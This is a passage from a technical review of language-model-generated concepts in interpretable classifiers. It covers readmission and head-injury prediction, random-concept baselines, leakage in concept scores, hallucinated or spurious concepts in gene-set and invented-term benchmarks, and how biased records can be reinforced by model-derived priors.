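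BC-LLM raised the AUC to 0.64, with an interval from 0.58 to 0.70. Boosting and a single round of proposals each scored 0.59, so neither improved on the original model. BC-LLM's improvement could be due to chance, because its interval includes the original model's 0.60, and an AUC of 0.64 is still weak.

The most common concepts on the saved lists were a history of drug use (76 per cent), a complex medical history (59 per cent), and hypertension and a weakly pumping heart (47 per cent each). All the published shares are close to multiples of one seventeenth, so they seem to come from only about 17 lists. Substance dependence, at 6 per cent, would then have been on just one. That share understates its importance, because the closely related "history of drug use" took its place on most of the other lists.

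Four clinicians rated the concepts for relevance to readmission, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), without knowing which method had produced each one. BC-LLM's concepts averaged 2.5, and those of the other methods, including the top features of the hospital's own model, averaged at most 2.1. The clinicians also liked that some concepts suggested actions, such as scheduling follow-up appointments. Their ratings are evidence that the concepts make medical sense, but the panel was small, came from one hospital, and judged only the questions and not the annotations. A question such as "What is the patient's weight?" may also seem less relevant than "Does the patient have uncontrolled diabetes?" just because it doesn't indicate which answer is worrying.

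### Bad concepts that predict well

In the 2026 study, Feng and colleagues built a system called HACHI, which replaces BC-LLM's random acceptance with a simpler greedy rule. It accepts the candidate concept that gives the best AUC on validation patients. They also added clinicians, who review the concepts after each complete run and change the instructions for the next.

One task was to predict which children with a head injury had a brain injury, using notes from 400 children who did and 400 who didn't. The first model had five concepts and an AUC of 0.92. One concept was "brain bleed", which doctors usually learn about only from a brain scan. The model was supposed to help them decide whether to order that scan. The team had already removed notes written after the scan, but many children had arrived with a diagnosis from another hospital, and their notes mentioned the diagnosis. The validation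 patients included such children too, so the concept predicted well for them.

Another concept was whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, whatever the score, which reflected how staff write notes rather than the child's condition. The team reworded the prompts to ask only about the patient and removed the children who already had scan results or a diagnosis. The AUC fell only to 0.90, so the original AUC had given little sign of the problem.

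In the second model, a normal coma score in a child aged two or over raised the predicted risk, the opposite of what doctors would expect. For the third model, the team accepted a concept only if its effect had the direction the language model predicted, and the AUC stayed at 0.90. This check can remove accidental reversals, but it would also reject a real effect that contradicts medical opinion.

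The third model still performed unevenly across the medical centre's two campuses, which its overall AUC did not show. Its AUC was 0.93 at one campus and 0.71 at the other, which had supplied only a quarter of the patients. Loss of consciousness, its strongest concept, separated the children well at the first campus but not at the second. When the team gave the campuses equal weight, the AUC rose to 0.80 at the second and stayed at 0.93 at the first. The clinicians and data scientists spent one or two hours on each round of review.

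## Whether the meaning of a concept affects the prediction

"Brain bleed" should never have been in the head injury model, but its score did at least depend on whether a child's notes mentioned bleeding. Image classifiers can reach high accuracy with concepts that have nothing to do with the images. High accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a concept bottleneck model's concepts are good, even though the model makes its prediction only from the concepts. Papers on these models mostly report the accuracy of the final prediction. Several groups have tested whether that accuracy depends on what the concepts mean by replacing them with nonsense.

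### Random words in place of descriptions

Menon and Vondrick had made CLIP more accurate by adding GPT-3's descriptions to the class names, as in "lemur which has a long tail". Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, investigated whether the content of the descriptions caused the improvement. They first gave every class the same random handful of descriptions, which therefore could not help to tell the classes apart. Then they replaced the descriptions with random words ("foot loud") and strings of characters ("jmhj, !J#m"), a method they call WaffleCLIP. The table gives the average accuracy of one version of CLIP over eight datasets:

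| Text added to the class name | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.3% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of the class | 58.6% |
| The same random descriptions for every class | 58.2% |
| Random words and characters | 58.6% |
| The class's own descriptions, with the words shuffled | 57.6% |
| Another class's descriptions | 55.0% |
| A broad category, such as "food" for a waffle | 59.0% |

On two other versions of CLIP, GPT-3's descriptions kept a lead of 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points over random text.

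Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging. Every prompt contains the class name, so CLIP turns "waffle, which has jmhj" into a vector close to the one for "waffle". Each addition moves the vector slightly in a different direction, and the average of 30 vectors represents the class more reliably than the vector from a single prompt. In another test, they scored each class by its best-matching description instead of the average. This should also have worked if the details mattered, but accuracy over eleven datasets fell from 56.1 to 54.7 per cent, just below the 55.0 per cent of CLIP without descriptions.

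CLIP does respond to what the words mean. Accuracy was lower with another class's descriptions than with none, and broad categories helped because many class names are ambiguous. "Boxer" could be a dog or an athlete until the prompt mentions a breed. On satellite photos, which had vague class names like "Industrial", adding "land use" raised accuracy from 40.8 to 48.9 per cent. GPT-3's descriptions also helped slightly. Adding them to random text and broad categories raised average accuracy from 59.5 to 60.2 per cent.

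### Nonsense concepts in a bottleneck

WaffleCLIP keeps the class name in every prompt, so the name could account for most of its accuracy. A concept bottleneck model has no class names among its concepts, but it can still classify accurately when those concepts are irrelevant or meaningless. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ImageNet100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. One concept list came from Wikipedia's page on Roman law and included "magistrate" and "ecclesiastical", and another consisted of random strings such as "gsankm". The model was more than 85 per cent accurate with either list, compared with 91.3 per cent for a linear classifier trained directly on the image vectors.

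The explanation is a short piece of algebra. An image network turns each photo into a vector z of d numbers. The concept layer multiplies z by a matrix W_c, with one row per concept, to get k concept scores. The final layer multiplies those scores by a second matrix, W_f, to get the class scores:

W_f (W_c z) = (W_f W_c) z = W z.

The two linear layers multiply into one, so the whole model is a linear classifier on the image vector z. If W_c has d independent rows, where d is the dimension of z, some matrix W_c⁺ satisfies W_c⁺W_c = I and recovers z from the scores. Setting the final layer to W_f = W W_c⁺ then gives W_f W_c = W for any linear classifier W. The best achievable classifier is therefore the same for any list of words that meets this condition.

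Suppose that the image vector has only two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and that z₁ alone separates cats from lorries. Two nonsense phrases happen to have the scores a = z₁ + z₂ and b = z₁ − z₂. A final layer with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 recovers z₁ exactly:

| Photo | z₁, z₂ | a | b | 0.5a + 0.5b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3, 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Lorry | 1, 3 | 4 | −2 | 1 |

If the list contains only the first phrase, both photos score 4, and no final layer can tell them apart. A single concept whose score is z₁ would separate them. The choice of concepts therefore matters most when the list is short. This fits the bird experiments by Shi and colleagues, in which concepts related to the class names did far better than random ones when the list had 50 concepts, but not when it had 200.

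Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, worked out how well a random list of k concepts can imitate a linear classifier with weights w. The expected squared error is at most

λ (1 − k/d) |w|² for k < d, and zero for k ≥ d,

where λ is the variance of the image vectors in the direction in which they vary most. For vectors of 512 numbers, 128 random concepts lower this limit by only a quarter.

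In practice, a random list often needs far fewer than d concepts. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that image vectors tend to vary in far fewer directions than they have entries. If the vectors lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions, m random concepts are enough to reconstruct them exactly. On the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, models with concepts from GPT-3 and other standard sources did only marginally better than models with the same number of random concepts.

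A list of excellent concepts and a list of Roman law terms can produce equally accurate classifiers, so accuracy is not evidence that a list is good. These results don't show that any particular list is bad, either. Anyone would notice that "magistrate" is out of place in the explanation of a cat photo, but "pointed ears" would look convincing even if the final layer used both scores in the same way.

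### Scores that carry more than their names

A formula in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures leakage, the information about the label in a concept's score that isn't part of the concept's meaning:

max(0, [I(score; label) − I(true value; label)] / H(label)).

H is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and I is how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about the other.

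Suppose a collection of photos shows two equally common species of blue bird, neither with a grey breast. The true value of "grey breast" is 0 in every photo, so it provides no information about the species. The similarity score could still be 0.20 for one species and 0.25 for the other, perhaps because people usually photograph the second against a grey sky. The score would then identify the species perfectly, and the leakage would be (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum. The explanation would list "grey breast" as the reason for the prediction, although no bird in the collection has one.

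The same could happen with hospital notes. For a patient who has never smoked, a language model might give "mentions smoking" a probability of 0.01 in a short routine note and 0.05 in a long one that expresses worry. A regression could then use the difference as a sign of a difficult stay.

In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) covered the parts of a hummingbird that a trained bird classifier's concepts refer to. The scores of several affected concepts rose instead of falling, and two of the four concepts they show became wrong, but the classifier still named the species correctly. Leakage would explain this, though the concepts they don't show may have been enough to identify the species.

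Skirzyński and colleagues provide more systematic evidence, using drawings of robots, with concepts written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one type of model, they replaced the graded concept scores with the yes-or-no answers they implied. This changed none of the answers, yet accuracy on the affected robots fell by 4 to 5 per cent. Supplying the correct answers lowered it by a similar amount. The model had evidently learned to rely on the gradations in the scores.

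A concept's score can also contain information about another concept. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) simulates an outcome that is a nonlinear function of one concept's score. A straight line fitted to that score explains about 80 per cent of the variation in the outcome. A second concept's score is a function of the first, so it adds no information, but a weighted sum of the two scores can fit the outcome much better. The second concept then appears in the explanation as if it had contributed information of its own.

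### Changing the layers or the scores

Tapli and colleagues address the algebraic problem by making the concept layer non-linear. They split it into two linear layers with a function between them that sets negative numbers to zero, so the matrices no longer multiply into one. With this change, replacing relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 percentage points. Accuracy was still about 60 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for guessing.

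The change also lowered accuracy when the concepts were relevant, from 88.0 to 82.3 per cent. Accuracy recovered to 85.6 per cent when the model also learned to imitate the ordinary linear classifier. Tapli and colleagues caution that models trained this way still need testing for leakage. Not every non-linear function helps. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that a sufficiently flexible final layer can undo a reversible function and reconstruct the image vector as before.

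Rounding concept scores to yes or no removes the values between 0 and 1. In the bird example, "grey breast" would be 0 for both species and could not help tell them apart. Rounding lowers accuracy only slightly when the model has learned its concepts from labelled examples. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports drops of 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points on three image collections. With shuffled concepts, the yes-or-no models in that paper fell to chance accuracy or close to it, while a label-free model with continuous scores stayed almost as accurate as before.

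A long list of yes-or-no values can still leak information if a program produces them by applying a cutoff to similarity scores. Each nonsense phrase then splits the images into two groups, and ten phrases can split them into as many as 1,024. Yes-or-no values protect better against leakage when they come from a model that reads the question and answers it. BC-LLM, which has a language model answer four to ten questions about each note, is less exposed to leakage than an image classifier with hundreds of similarity scores, although it allows probabilities for unclear notes.

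### Scoring a concept list before training

Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to reject an unsuitable list before anyone trains a classifier. A vision-language model scores each image against every concept, and the scores are converted into positive shares that add up to 1. The entropy of the shares p is

H = −Σ p ln p.

For four concepts with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.25 + 3 × 0.23 = 0.94. Four equal shares give the maximum, ln 4 = 1.39. Low entropy means a few concepts stand out in each image, which Tapli and colleagues take as a sign that the list suits the images.

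They used the 100 highest-scoring concepts for each image, so the maximum was ln 100 = 4.61. The table gives the averages with two vision-language models, SAIL and CLIP:

| Concept list | Objects, SAIL | Birds, SAIL | Scenes, SAIL | Objects, CLIP | Birds, CLIP | Scenes, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.66 | 4.31 | 3.08 | 4.48 | 4.46 | 4.48 |
| Roman law | 4.50 | 4.49 | 4.51 | 4.48 | 4.42 | 4.47 |
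| Random strings | 4.57 | 4.55 | 4.57 | 4.56 | 4.54 | 4.56 |

With SAIL, the list of relevant concepts clearly outperforms the Roman law list on objects and scenes. With CLIP, which most of these systems use, the Roman law list matches the relevant one on objects and outperforms it on birds and scenes. Tapli and colleagues accept that no single threshold works for every vision-language model, but on these figures even the ranking of the lists is unreliable with CLIP.

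They also tried using entropy to clean up a list in which a quarter of the concepts were random words and the rest were bird attributes. They report that random words made up 17.9 per cent of the concepts removed using entropy, compared with 13.7 per cent of those removed at random. Random removal should give about 25 per cent, so either the percentages measure something else or the entropy method did worse than chance.

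A more basic limitation is that entropy depends on how unequal the shares are, not on which concept has the largest one. A list that gives "side doors" a share of 0.7 for every cat scores 0.94, the same as a list that gives that share to "whiskers".

### Fewer concepts per decision

Because long lists cause the problem, Srivastava and colleagues recommend comparing models at the same number of effective concepts, the average number that the final layer uses for each class. They suggest five as a standard. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) uses a generalised version of this count.

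*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) measured how well random phrases work as concepts when their number is limited. Each phrase joined one to five words from a list of about 500,000 English words, and the task was to sort pictures into the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Eight phrases gave an accuracy of 63 per cent, 32 gave 84 per cent and 64 gave 90 per cent. Guessing would give 10 per cent, and a linear classifier on all 512 numbers of the image vector reached 94.6 per cent. Limiting the number of concepts therefore makes meaningless phrases much less effective, but eight were still enough to classify most of the pictures correctly.

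Their remedy is to arrange the classes in a tree. The first step might separate animals from vehicles, and later steps separate smaller groups. Each step uses only its own concepts. An ordinary "flat" model, with all its concepts in one layer, used "vehicle body paint" and "side doors" to recognise a cat. In the tree, those concepts belong to the vehicle branch, so the model doesn't use them to tell a cat from a dog. On CIFAR-10, the tree used about 7 concepts per class and the flat models about 57.

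Wang and Paschke compared both designs with random phrases and with the concepts that LaBo's language model had written, using equally long lists for each dataset:

| Dataset | Concepts | Flat, random | Flat, LaBo | Tree, random | Tree, LaBo's concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 76.5% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 62.0% | 72.3% |
| Human actions | 202 | 79.2% | 84.6% | 72.8% | 84.6% |
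| 200 bird species | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 47.1% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 72.8% | 72.9% | 69.6% | 72.9% |

In the flat model, LaBo's concepts added 13 percentage points of accuracy on birds, 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and almost nothing on ImageNet, where there were more concepts than dimensions in the image vector. The tree did about as well as the flat model with real concepts and clearly worse with random ones, so its accuracy depends more on which concepts it has than the flat model's does.

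The two lists differ in selection as well as meaning. Wang and Paschke picked the tree's real concepts with a lasso on the training labels and describe no such selection for the random phrases. In a separate test, they filled the tree with concepts chosen at random from LaBo's. Accuracy was 81.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 57.5 per cent on birds, compared with 92.3 and 65.8 per cent for concepts chosen by the lasso. If the two sets of experiments are comparable, selection accounts for about 11 of the 16 points between random phrases and the best concepts on CIFAR-10, and about 8 of the 19 on birds.

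A tree can also use real concepts that are wrong for the image. For a correctly classified photo of bowling, one of the most active concepts was "colored cue ball markings", which belongs to billiards.

### Fixing the final layer

In all these models, training adjusts the final layer to whatever the scores contain. In one test, Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the trained final layer with a fixed rule based on the concepts' meanings. They could do this because the test used drawings of single objects in 36 classes, each a combination of shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square.

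| Source of the concept labels | Trained final layer | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | 100% |
| CLIP similarity | 99% | 54% |
| An object detector | 100% | 4% |

Guessing would give about 3 per cent. The object detector had been trained on natural photos and performed poorly on drawn shapes, but the trained layer hid this completely. The test requires concepts that define the classes exactly, and no concepts define readmission that way. A hospital can apply a weaker version by fixing only the direction of each effect, as the clinicians and data scientists did in the third head injury model.

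### The comparison that generated concepts need

When researchers cite accuracy as evidence for generated concepts, they should also report the accuracy of a second classifier built from random phrases, with the same number of phrases, scoring model, selection on the training labels and kind of final layer. Only the difference in accuracy can be credited to the meaning of the concepts. The comparison needs more than one random list because the results vary. With eight phrases on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation between runs was 4 percentage points.

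A third classifier, trained directly on the image vectors, was 73.0 per cent accurate on ImageNet, only 0.2 points above the flat model with random phrases. That difference is the most that better concepts could have added, so even a perfect list of 1,000 concepts would have scored about the same as random phrases. Researchers would have to shorten the list to learn anything about its quality.

A hospital can make the same comparison with its notes. After a language model proposes ten questions for predicting readmission, the hospital can also have it answer ten irrelevant ones for each note, such as whether the note mentions a day of the week. If the proposed questions reach an AUC of 0.64 and the irrelevant ones reach 0.62, most of the improvement over guessing could be achieved without any medical concepts, perhaps from the length or style of the notes.

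## False, irrelevant and spurious concepts

When a concept list beats a list of random phrases, this shows that the meanings of its concepts add something to accuracy, but not which concepts are sound. A proposed concept can be faulty in three ways before anyone annotates a case. A hallucinated concept is false of the domain or refers to nothing. An irrelevant concept is true but has no bearing on the task or cannot be observed in the data. A spurious concept predicts the label in the data at hand through an association that will not hold elsewhere.

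The image classifiers in *Language in a Bottle*, which introduced LaBo, relied on several false or irrelevant concepts. For horses, the three concepts with the largest weights included "large bed in the back for carrying cargo", which describes a truck, another class in the same dataset. For the Arctic tern, they included the bird's breeding grounds in Greenland, Iceland and northern Russia, which are correct but can't be seen in a photo of the bird. A concept for the Barberton daisy gave it the scientific name of the dandelion, which is wrong and also can't be seen in a photo.

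Some cases are harder to classify. The tern's breeding grounds would become relevant if every photo came with a record of where it was taken. One of the top concepts for frogs was "two short, sharp horns", which fits only a few species of horned frog. The fishing rod in photos of tench becomes a spurious concept if the classifier will also be used on aquarium photos.

The asthma example shows that the wording matters too. "Asthmatic patients with pneumonia died less often in these hospitals" is true but describes a spurious association, while "Asthma protects against dying of pneumonia" is false. If a language model proposes only the question "Does the patient have asthma?", it is unclear which of these claims the proposal rests on, so a reviewer should also ask for the expected direction of the effect and the reason for it.

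### How people rated generated concepts

*Language in a Bottle* also reports ratings by people, for concepts that GPT-3 wrote. For each of 11 image collections, the researchers took 20 classes and the five concepts with the largest weights for each class. Three paid online workers judged each concept on two measures:

- **Factuality** is the share of ten photos of the class that the concept describes.
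- **Groundability** is the share of the ten photos with the highest CLIP scores for the concept that really show it.

The concept "red" is factual for apples but not for bananas, regardless of how CLIP scores it. It is well grounded if the photos that CLIP ranks highest for "red" show red things.

The table compares LaBo with two variants. One picks concepts at random from the same candidates. The other starts training with random weights, whereas LaBo's starting weights link each concept to the class GPT-3 wrote it for.

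| Average over 11 collections | LaBo | Random choice of concepts | Random starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 24.0% | 22.8% | 14.1% |
| Groundability | 14.1% | 22.5% | 20.2% |
| Concepts that no photo can show | 4.8% | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| Nonsensical concepts | 8.0% | 9.6% | 8.7% |
| Concepts with words the raters didn't know | 10.2% | 10.5% | 10.7% |

A factuality of 24 per cent means that a typical concept fitted only two or three of ten photos of its own class. The measure mixes false concepts with true ones that are hard to see, so this doesn't mean that three-quarters of the concepts are false. A lemur's tail may be behind a branch, for example, and some of the collections consist of tiny, blurred pictures. The raters were also not specialists, and factuality was lowest for flowers and aircraft, at about 11.5 per cent each.

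The concepts LaBo selected were less groundable than randomly chosen ones, although they gave slightly higher accuracy (85.7 against 85.1 per cent with all the training images). LaBo selects concepts that distinguish the classes, which tend to be more specific, and CLIP recognises specific concepts less well. Selecting concepts for predictive accuracy can therefore make the explanations worse.

In the researchers' ImageNet tests, GPT-3's concepts still did better on both measures than concepts taken from Wikipedia sentences or dictionary definitions. Current language models probably produce less nonsense than GPT-3 did, but a better language model doesn't improve CLIP's recognition. Debole and colleagues note that irrelevant and non-visual concepts can survive the filters in such systems and still affect their decisions.

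### Names for random sets of genes

These ratings can't show whether a language model would decline to propose anything when there is nothing to find. Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2025) tested this with groups of genes in *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*. Some groups came from the Gene Ontology, an expert vocabulary that lists which genes take part in which process. Others had half their genes replaced with random ones, and the rest were entirely random. The researchers asked five language models to name the function shared by the genes in each group and give a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence was 0, the models were to answer "system of unrelated proteins" instead of naming a function.

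GPT-4 declined to name 87 per cent of the random groups of genes and invented a shared function for the other 13 per cent. It gave 96 per cent of the real groups medium or high confidence. The other four models, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Mixtral Instruct and Llama 2, were falsely confident about random groups. Llama 2's confidence did not drop significantly even when all the genes were random.

GPT-3.5 named the real groups about as well as GPT-4 did, so a test with only real groups would have missed the most important difference between them. The statistical method biologists usually use, which looks for known functions that are over-represented in a group, found a significant function for 27 per cent of the random groups. GPT-4 assigned a function to a smaller share of them.

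The effect of a 13 per cent error rate depends on how many of the groups are meaningless. If half the groups from an experiment are meaningless, about 13/(13 + 96) = 12 per cent of the groups that GPT-4 names will be meaningless too. If 80 per cent are, the share rises to 35 per cent. The same problem arises when a hospital asks for concepts in data that contain few real ones.

The supporting text was more reliable than the references. Four scientists checked 403 sentences that GPT-4 had written about 20 groups of genes from experiments and could verify 88 per cent of them. Most of the other sentences were speculation, and 15 assigned a gene the wrong function. A separate GPT-4 program added 489 citations, and in 22 per cent of them the cited paper's title and abstract did not clearly support the sentence.

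Newer models decline to answer more often, at least when they have documents to read. *Affinage* (2026) describes a system that summarises the literature on a gene. For 20 genes, the articles established no mechanism, so the right response was to write nothing. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an account for 19 of them, while Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 abstained on all but one. This is a large improvement between closely related models, but 20 genes is a small sample, and a gap may be easier to notice in supplied articles than in memory.

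### Terms that do not exist

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested a simpler kind of hallucination, about things that don't exist. They made 62,411 invented terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "hemophilia lymphoma". They kept only those with no exact match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents and asked 23 language models about them. An answer counted as a hallucination if it treated the term as real without enough caution.

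The wording of the question made a great difference. The table shows how often five of the models accepted invented medical, scientific and legal terms:

| Model | Asked whether the term exists | Asked what it means |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.2% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% |

Asking what a term means implies that the term exists, and most models answer as if it does. Medical training did not reliably prevent this. A medical version of Gemma accepted invented medical terms about half as often as the ordinary version, but a medical version of Mistral accepted them more often than the model it was built from.

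Models also accepted plausible-sounding terms somewhat more often. Acceptance had a rank correlation of 0.19 with the probability that a language model assigns to the term's wording, and 0.21 with the term's similarity to the real one it came from. Both correlations are weak, since a correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in ranks. Discarding every odd-sounding candidate would therefore leave most of the problem in place.

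A high refusal rate can also be misleading. The models that most often rejected invented terms also tended to decline questions about common real ones. Models' abstention rates on invented terms correlated strongly with their rates on rare real terms (0.78) and much more weakly with their rates on common ones (0.31). A model that checks a hospital's concepts may therefore reject a rare disease as invented or accept an invented disease as real.

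Jung and Gonen did not test the largest models from OpenAI or Anthropic. They observe that chatbots with web search often recognise that a term is invented because the search finds nothing. A hospital that keeps its checker offline for privacy cannot use web search in this way.

### When one model checks another

Many systems use a second language model to review the first model's candidates. This catches careless errors well but is less effective against plausible ones. A language model tends to write phrases that its training makes probable, so the concepts it invents are already more plausible than a random sample of inventions. A reviewer trained on similar text will rate many of the same phrases as plausible.

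Suppose that each of two reviewers wrongly accepts a share p of the invented concepts, and that their errors have correlation ρ. Both accept the same invented concept with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If each reviewer misses 10 per cent of the invented concepts and their errors are independent, 1 per cent get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, 9.1 per cent do, so the second reviewer catches fewer than one in ten of those the first missed. Zou and Liu found correlations of about 0.9 between the errors of Claude and Gemini when the models guessed effect sizes, but the correlation may be lower for invented concepts.

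The first question in the reviewer's prompt should therefore be whether the thing exists. "How strongly does this syndrome predict readmission?" assumes that the syndrome exists, and so does a question about its meaning.

Outside databases are a more independent check on a model's claims than a second model's memory. Wang and colleagues report that when GeneAgent compared 15,903 of its own claims about genes with biological databases, the databases supported 84 per cent and contradicted 8 per cent. Most of the rest had no clear verdict. The system excluded any database that had supplied the group of genes being tested, so that it couldn't look up the answer. GeneAgent still uses a language model to interpret the records, so its claims and its checks can share some errors.

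### Why held-out patients approve a spurious concept

Whether a concept is spurious depends on where a hospital got its data and where it will use the model, so it can't be looked up in a reference work. Testing the model on held-out patients won't show it either if they come from the same place as the training patients.

Suppose that a language model proposes the question "Did a social worker see the patient?" as a predictor of readmission. At hospital A, nurses call a social worker when they doubt that a patient will cope at home. At hospital B, social workers arrange home visits for as many patients as they can, and these visits prevent some readmissions. Each hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 200 return:

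| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Seen by a social worker, among the 200 who returned | 140 | 60 |
| Seen by a social worker, among the 800 who did not | 160 | 400 |
| Return rate if seen | 47% | 13% |
| Return rate if not seen | 9% | 26% |
| AUC, if being seen counts as a sign of risk | 0.75 | 0.40 |

The AUC of a yes-or-no concept is the average of the share of returning patients who have it and the share of other patients who don't. At hospital A, that is (0.70 + 0.80)/2 = 0.75.

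If hospital A fits its model on half of its patients and tests it on the other half, the concept will do about equally well on both. Compared with giving everyone a 20 per cent risk, it raises the log-likelihood of 500 held-out patients by about 44, so BC-LLM's acceptance rule would accept it every time. More patients from hospital A would only strengthen the evidence for it. At hospital B, the same model would assign a 47 per cent risk to patients of whom 13 per cent return.

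The concept is true, visible in the notes and useful at hospital A as long as the nurses there keep their habit. It becomes spurious when hospital A sells the model to hospital B or changes its own routine. The confounded X-rays used to test KnoBo were similar, in that a pattern in the training images reversed in the test images.

Testing on patients from hospital B would show that this concept is spurious, but a second hospital isn't always enough. If both hospitals call social workers for the same reason, the concept will pass the test at both. An association can also differ between hospitals without being spurious, for example if almost every patient at one of them smokes, so a difference is a reason to find out how each hospital produces its records.

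### Asking models to remove suspicious concepts

A developer with only one source of data has to judge from the meaning of a concept whether its association will last. Kim, Wang and Qiu (2024), in *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort*, tried to automate this for images:

1. GPT-3 proposes concepts for each class.
2. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, describes every training image in a sentence, and GPT-3 reduces the sentence to keywords.
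3. A program calculates the correlation between each keyword and the label, and marks the keywords above 0.3.
4. The program deletes every proposed concept that resembles a marked keyword.

They tested the method on Waterbirds, an image dataset in which researchers had pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that most land birds appear on land and most water birds on water. The third step linked "tree" to land birds, and the fourth step removes concepts like this.

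Correlation alone doesn't show whether a term describes the background or a real property of the bird. Suppose "tree" appears in 60 of 100 descriptions of land birds and 10 of 100 descriptions of water birds, so its correlation with the land-bird label is 0.52. If "long beak" appears in 5 of the land-bird descriptions and 40 of the water-bird ones, its correlation with the water-bird label is 0.42, and the program would delete both terms. The method works best when the short descriptions mention the scenery and leave out the details of the bird. On hospital notes, it could delete the strongest real risk factors.

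Concept scores can still reveal an image's background after the background concepts are removed. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether the background was land or water from the scores of 112 concepts that describe only birds. It was right 72.8 per cent of the time with scores from CLIP, but only 53.0 per cent with yes-or-no scores from a model trained on human annotations, where guessing would give 50 per cent. CLIP may have learned to associate the features of water birds with water, and its graded scores can leak this background information. The pipeline therefore uses LLaVA to answer yes or no for each concept, which introduces annotation errors.

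### Removing concepts and retraining

An expert can judge whether a concept is spurious, which a correlation alone doesn't show. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, let a person inspect the concepts of a trained model and mark the undesirable ones. They point out that deleting these concepts may not be enough, because the remaining concepts may still carry some of the deleted information, as in the bird experiment, and a model that relied heavily on the deleted concepts may have learned little else.

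Their method, CBDebug, therefore uses the deleted concepts once more, to change the training data. It scores every training image on them and gives more weight to the images that break the pattern. To find the weights, it shuffles the labels, which destroys any link between background and bird, and trains a classifier to tell the real pairs of score and label from the shuffled ones. If η is the probability that a pair comes from the shuffled set, the image gets the weight

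u = η / (1 − η).

Suppose there are 100 water birds, 90 of them on water, and 100 land birds, 90 of them on land. Water birds on water make up 45 per cent of the real pairs but only 25 per cent of the shuffled pairs, so each gets a weight of 0.25/0.45 = 0.56. Water birds on land make up 5 per cent of the real pairs and 25 per cent of the shuffled pairs, so each gets a weight of 5. For each kind of bird, the 90 ordinary images and the 10 unusual ones then have a total weight of 50 each, so the background no longer predicts the bird.

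Giving ten images so much weight can make training unstable, so CBDebug also alters some of the ordinary images, for instance by blending a picture of bamboo into a photo of a water bird on water. It then retrains the whole model.

CBDebug raised accuracy on the group the original model served worst, such as water birds on land, by as much as 26 per cent over that model. It also gave strong results when a language model did the marking instead of a person. But backgrounds in bird photos are easy to recognise as irrelevant. In the hospital example, the reviewer would have to know why nurses at hospital A call a social worker, and couldn't learn that from the concept's name.

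A reviewer also can't mark a concept as spurious for one class and keep it for another. But a person can keep a concept with a doubtful explanation because it will work where the model will be used, and a purely automatic method lacks that information.

### A prior with the same bias as the data

All the data-based checks in earlier sections treat the recorded outcome as correct. When the records are biased and the language model has learned the same bias, its proposals agree with the records, and every such check counts that agreement as success.

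Suppose a hospital wants to predict how much home nursing patients need, but its records show how much they received. Patients from one district, where most people belong to an ethnic minority, received less than others with the same needs. If the records measured need, the district's coefficient would be 0, but a regression on the records gives −0.3. A language model trained on text about similar practices elsewhere also predicts a coefficient of −0.3.

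With 20 patients, a noise variance of 1 and a prior variance of 0.05, the language model's guess and the data get equal weight, and the combined estimate is −0.3. A prior of the same width centred on zero would have given −0.15. The supposedly uninformed prior therefore halves the bias, while the language model's prior leaves it unchanged.

None of the safeguards for elicited priors would detect this bias. If the other guesses fit the records equally well, choosing the prior's width from the data would give the guesses full weight, because they match the estimates. A Bayes factor would favour the language model's prior for the same reason. The biased prior would also reduce the error on held-out patients from the same records, and an anonymised control would show that the variable names had helped.

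Asking more models can't remove a bias that they share, and multiplying their bell curves only makes the biased estimate look more certain. Zou and Liu's audit would also miss a bias that a prior shares with a real dataset, such as the California housing data, because it treats the coefficients from a regression on the full dataset as the true ones.

Leaving ethnicity out of the table does not solve the problem, because the district is a proxy for it, as a patient's first language or first name might be. Language models can propose such proxies without being asked. In the invented data on doctors and nurses, GPT-4 proposed a column for names ending in "a", which was a proxy for sex. Deleting one proxy column may achieve little if the others still contain the same information.

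The hospital can look for features that stand in for a protected group with the test that Kim and colleagues used for backgrounds. It trains a classifier to predict the group from the remaining features, which requires knowing the group of at least some patients. If the predictions are much better than chance, the features carry information about the group. That alone doesn't prove unfair treatment, since a disease can be more common in one group than in another.

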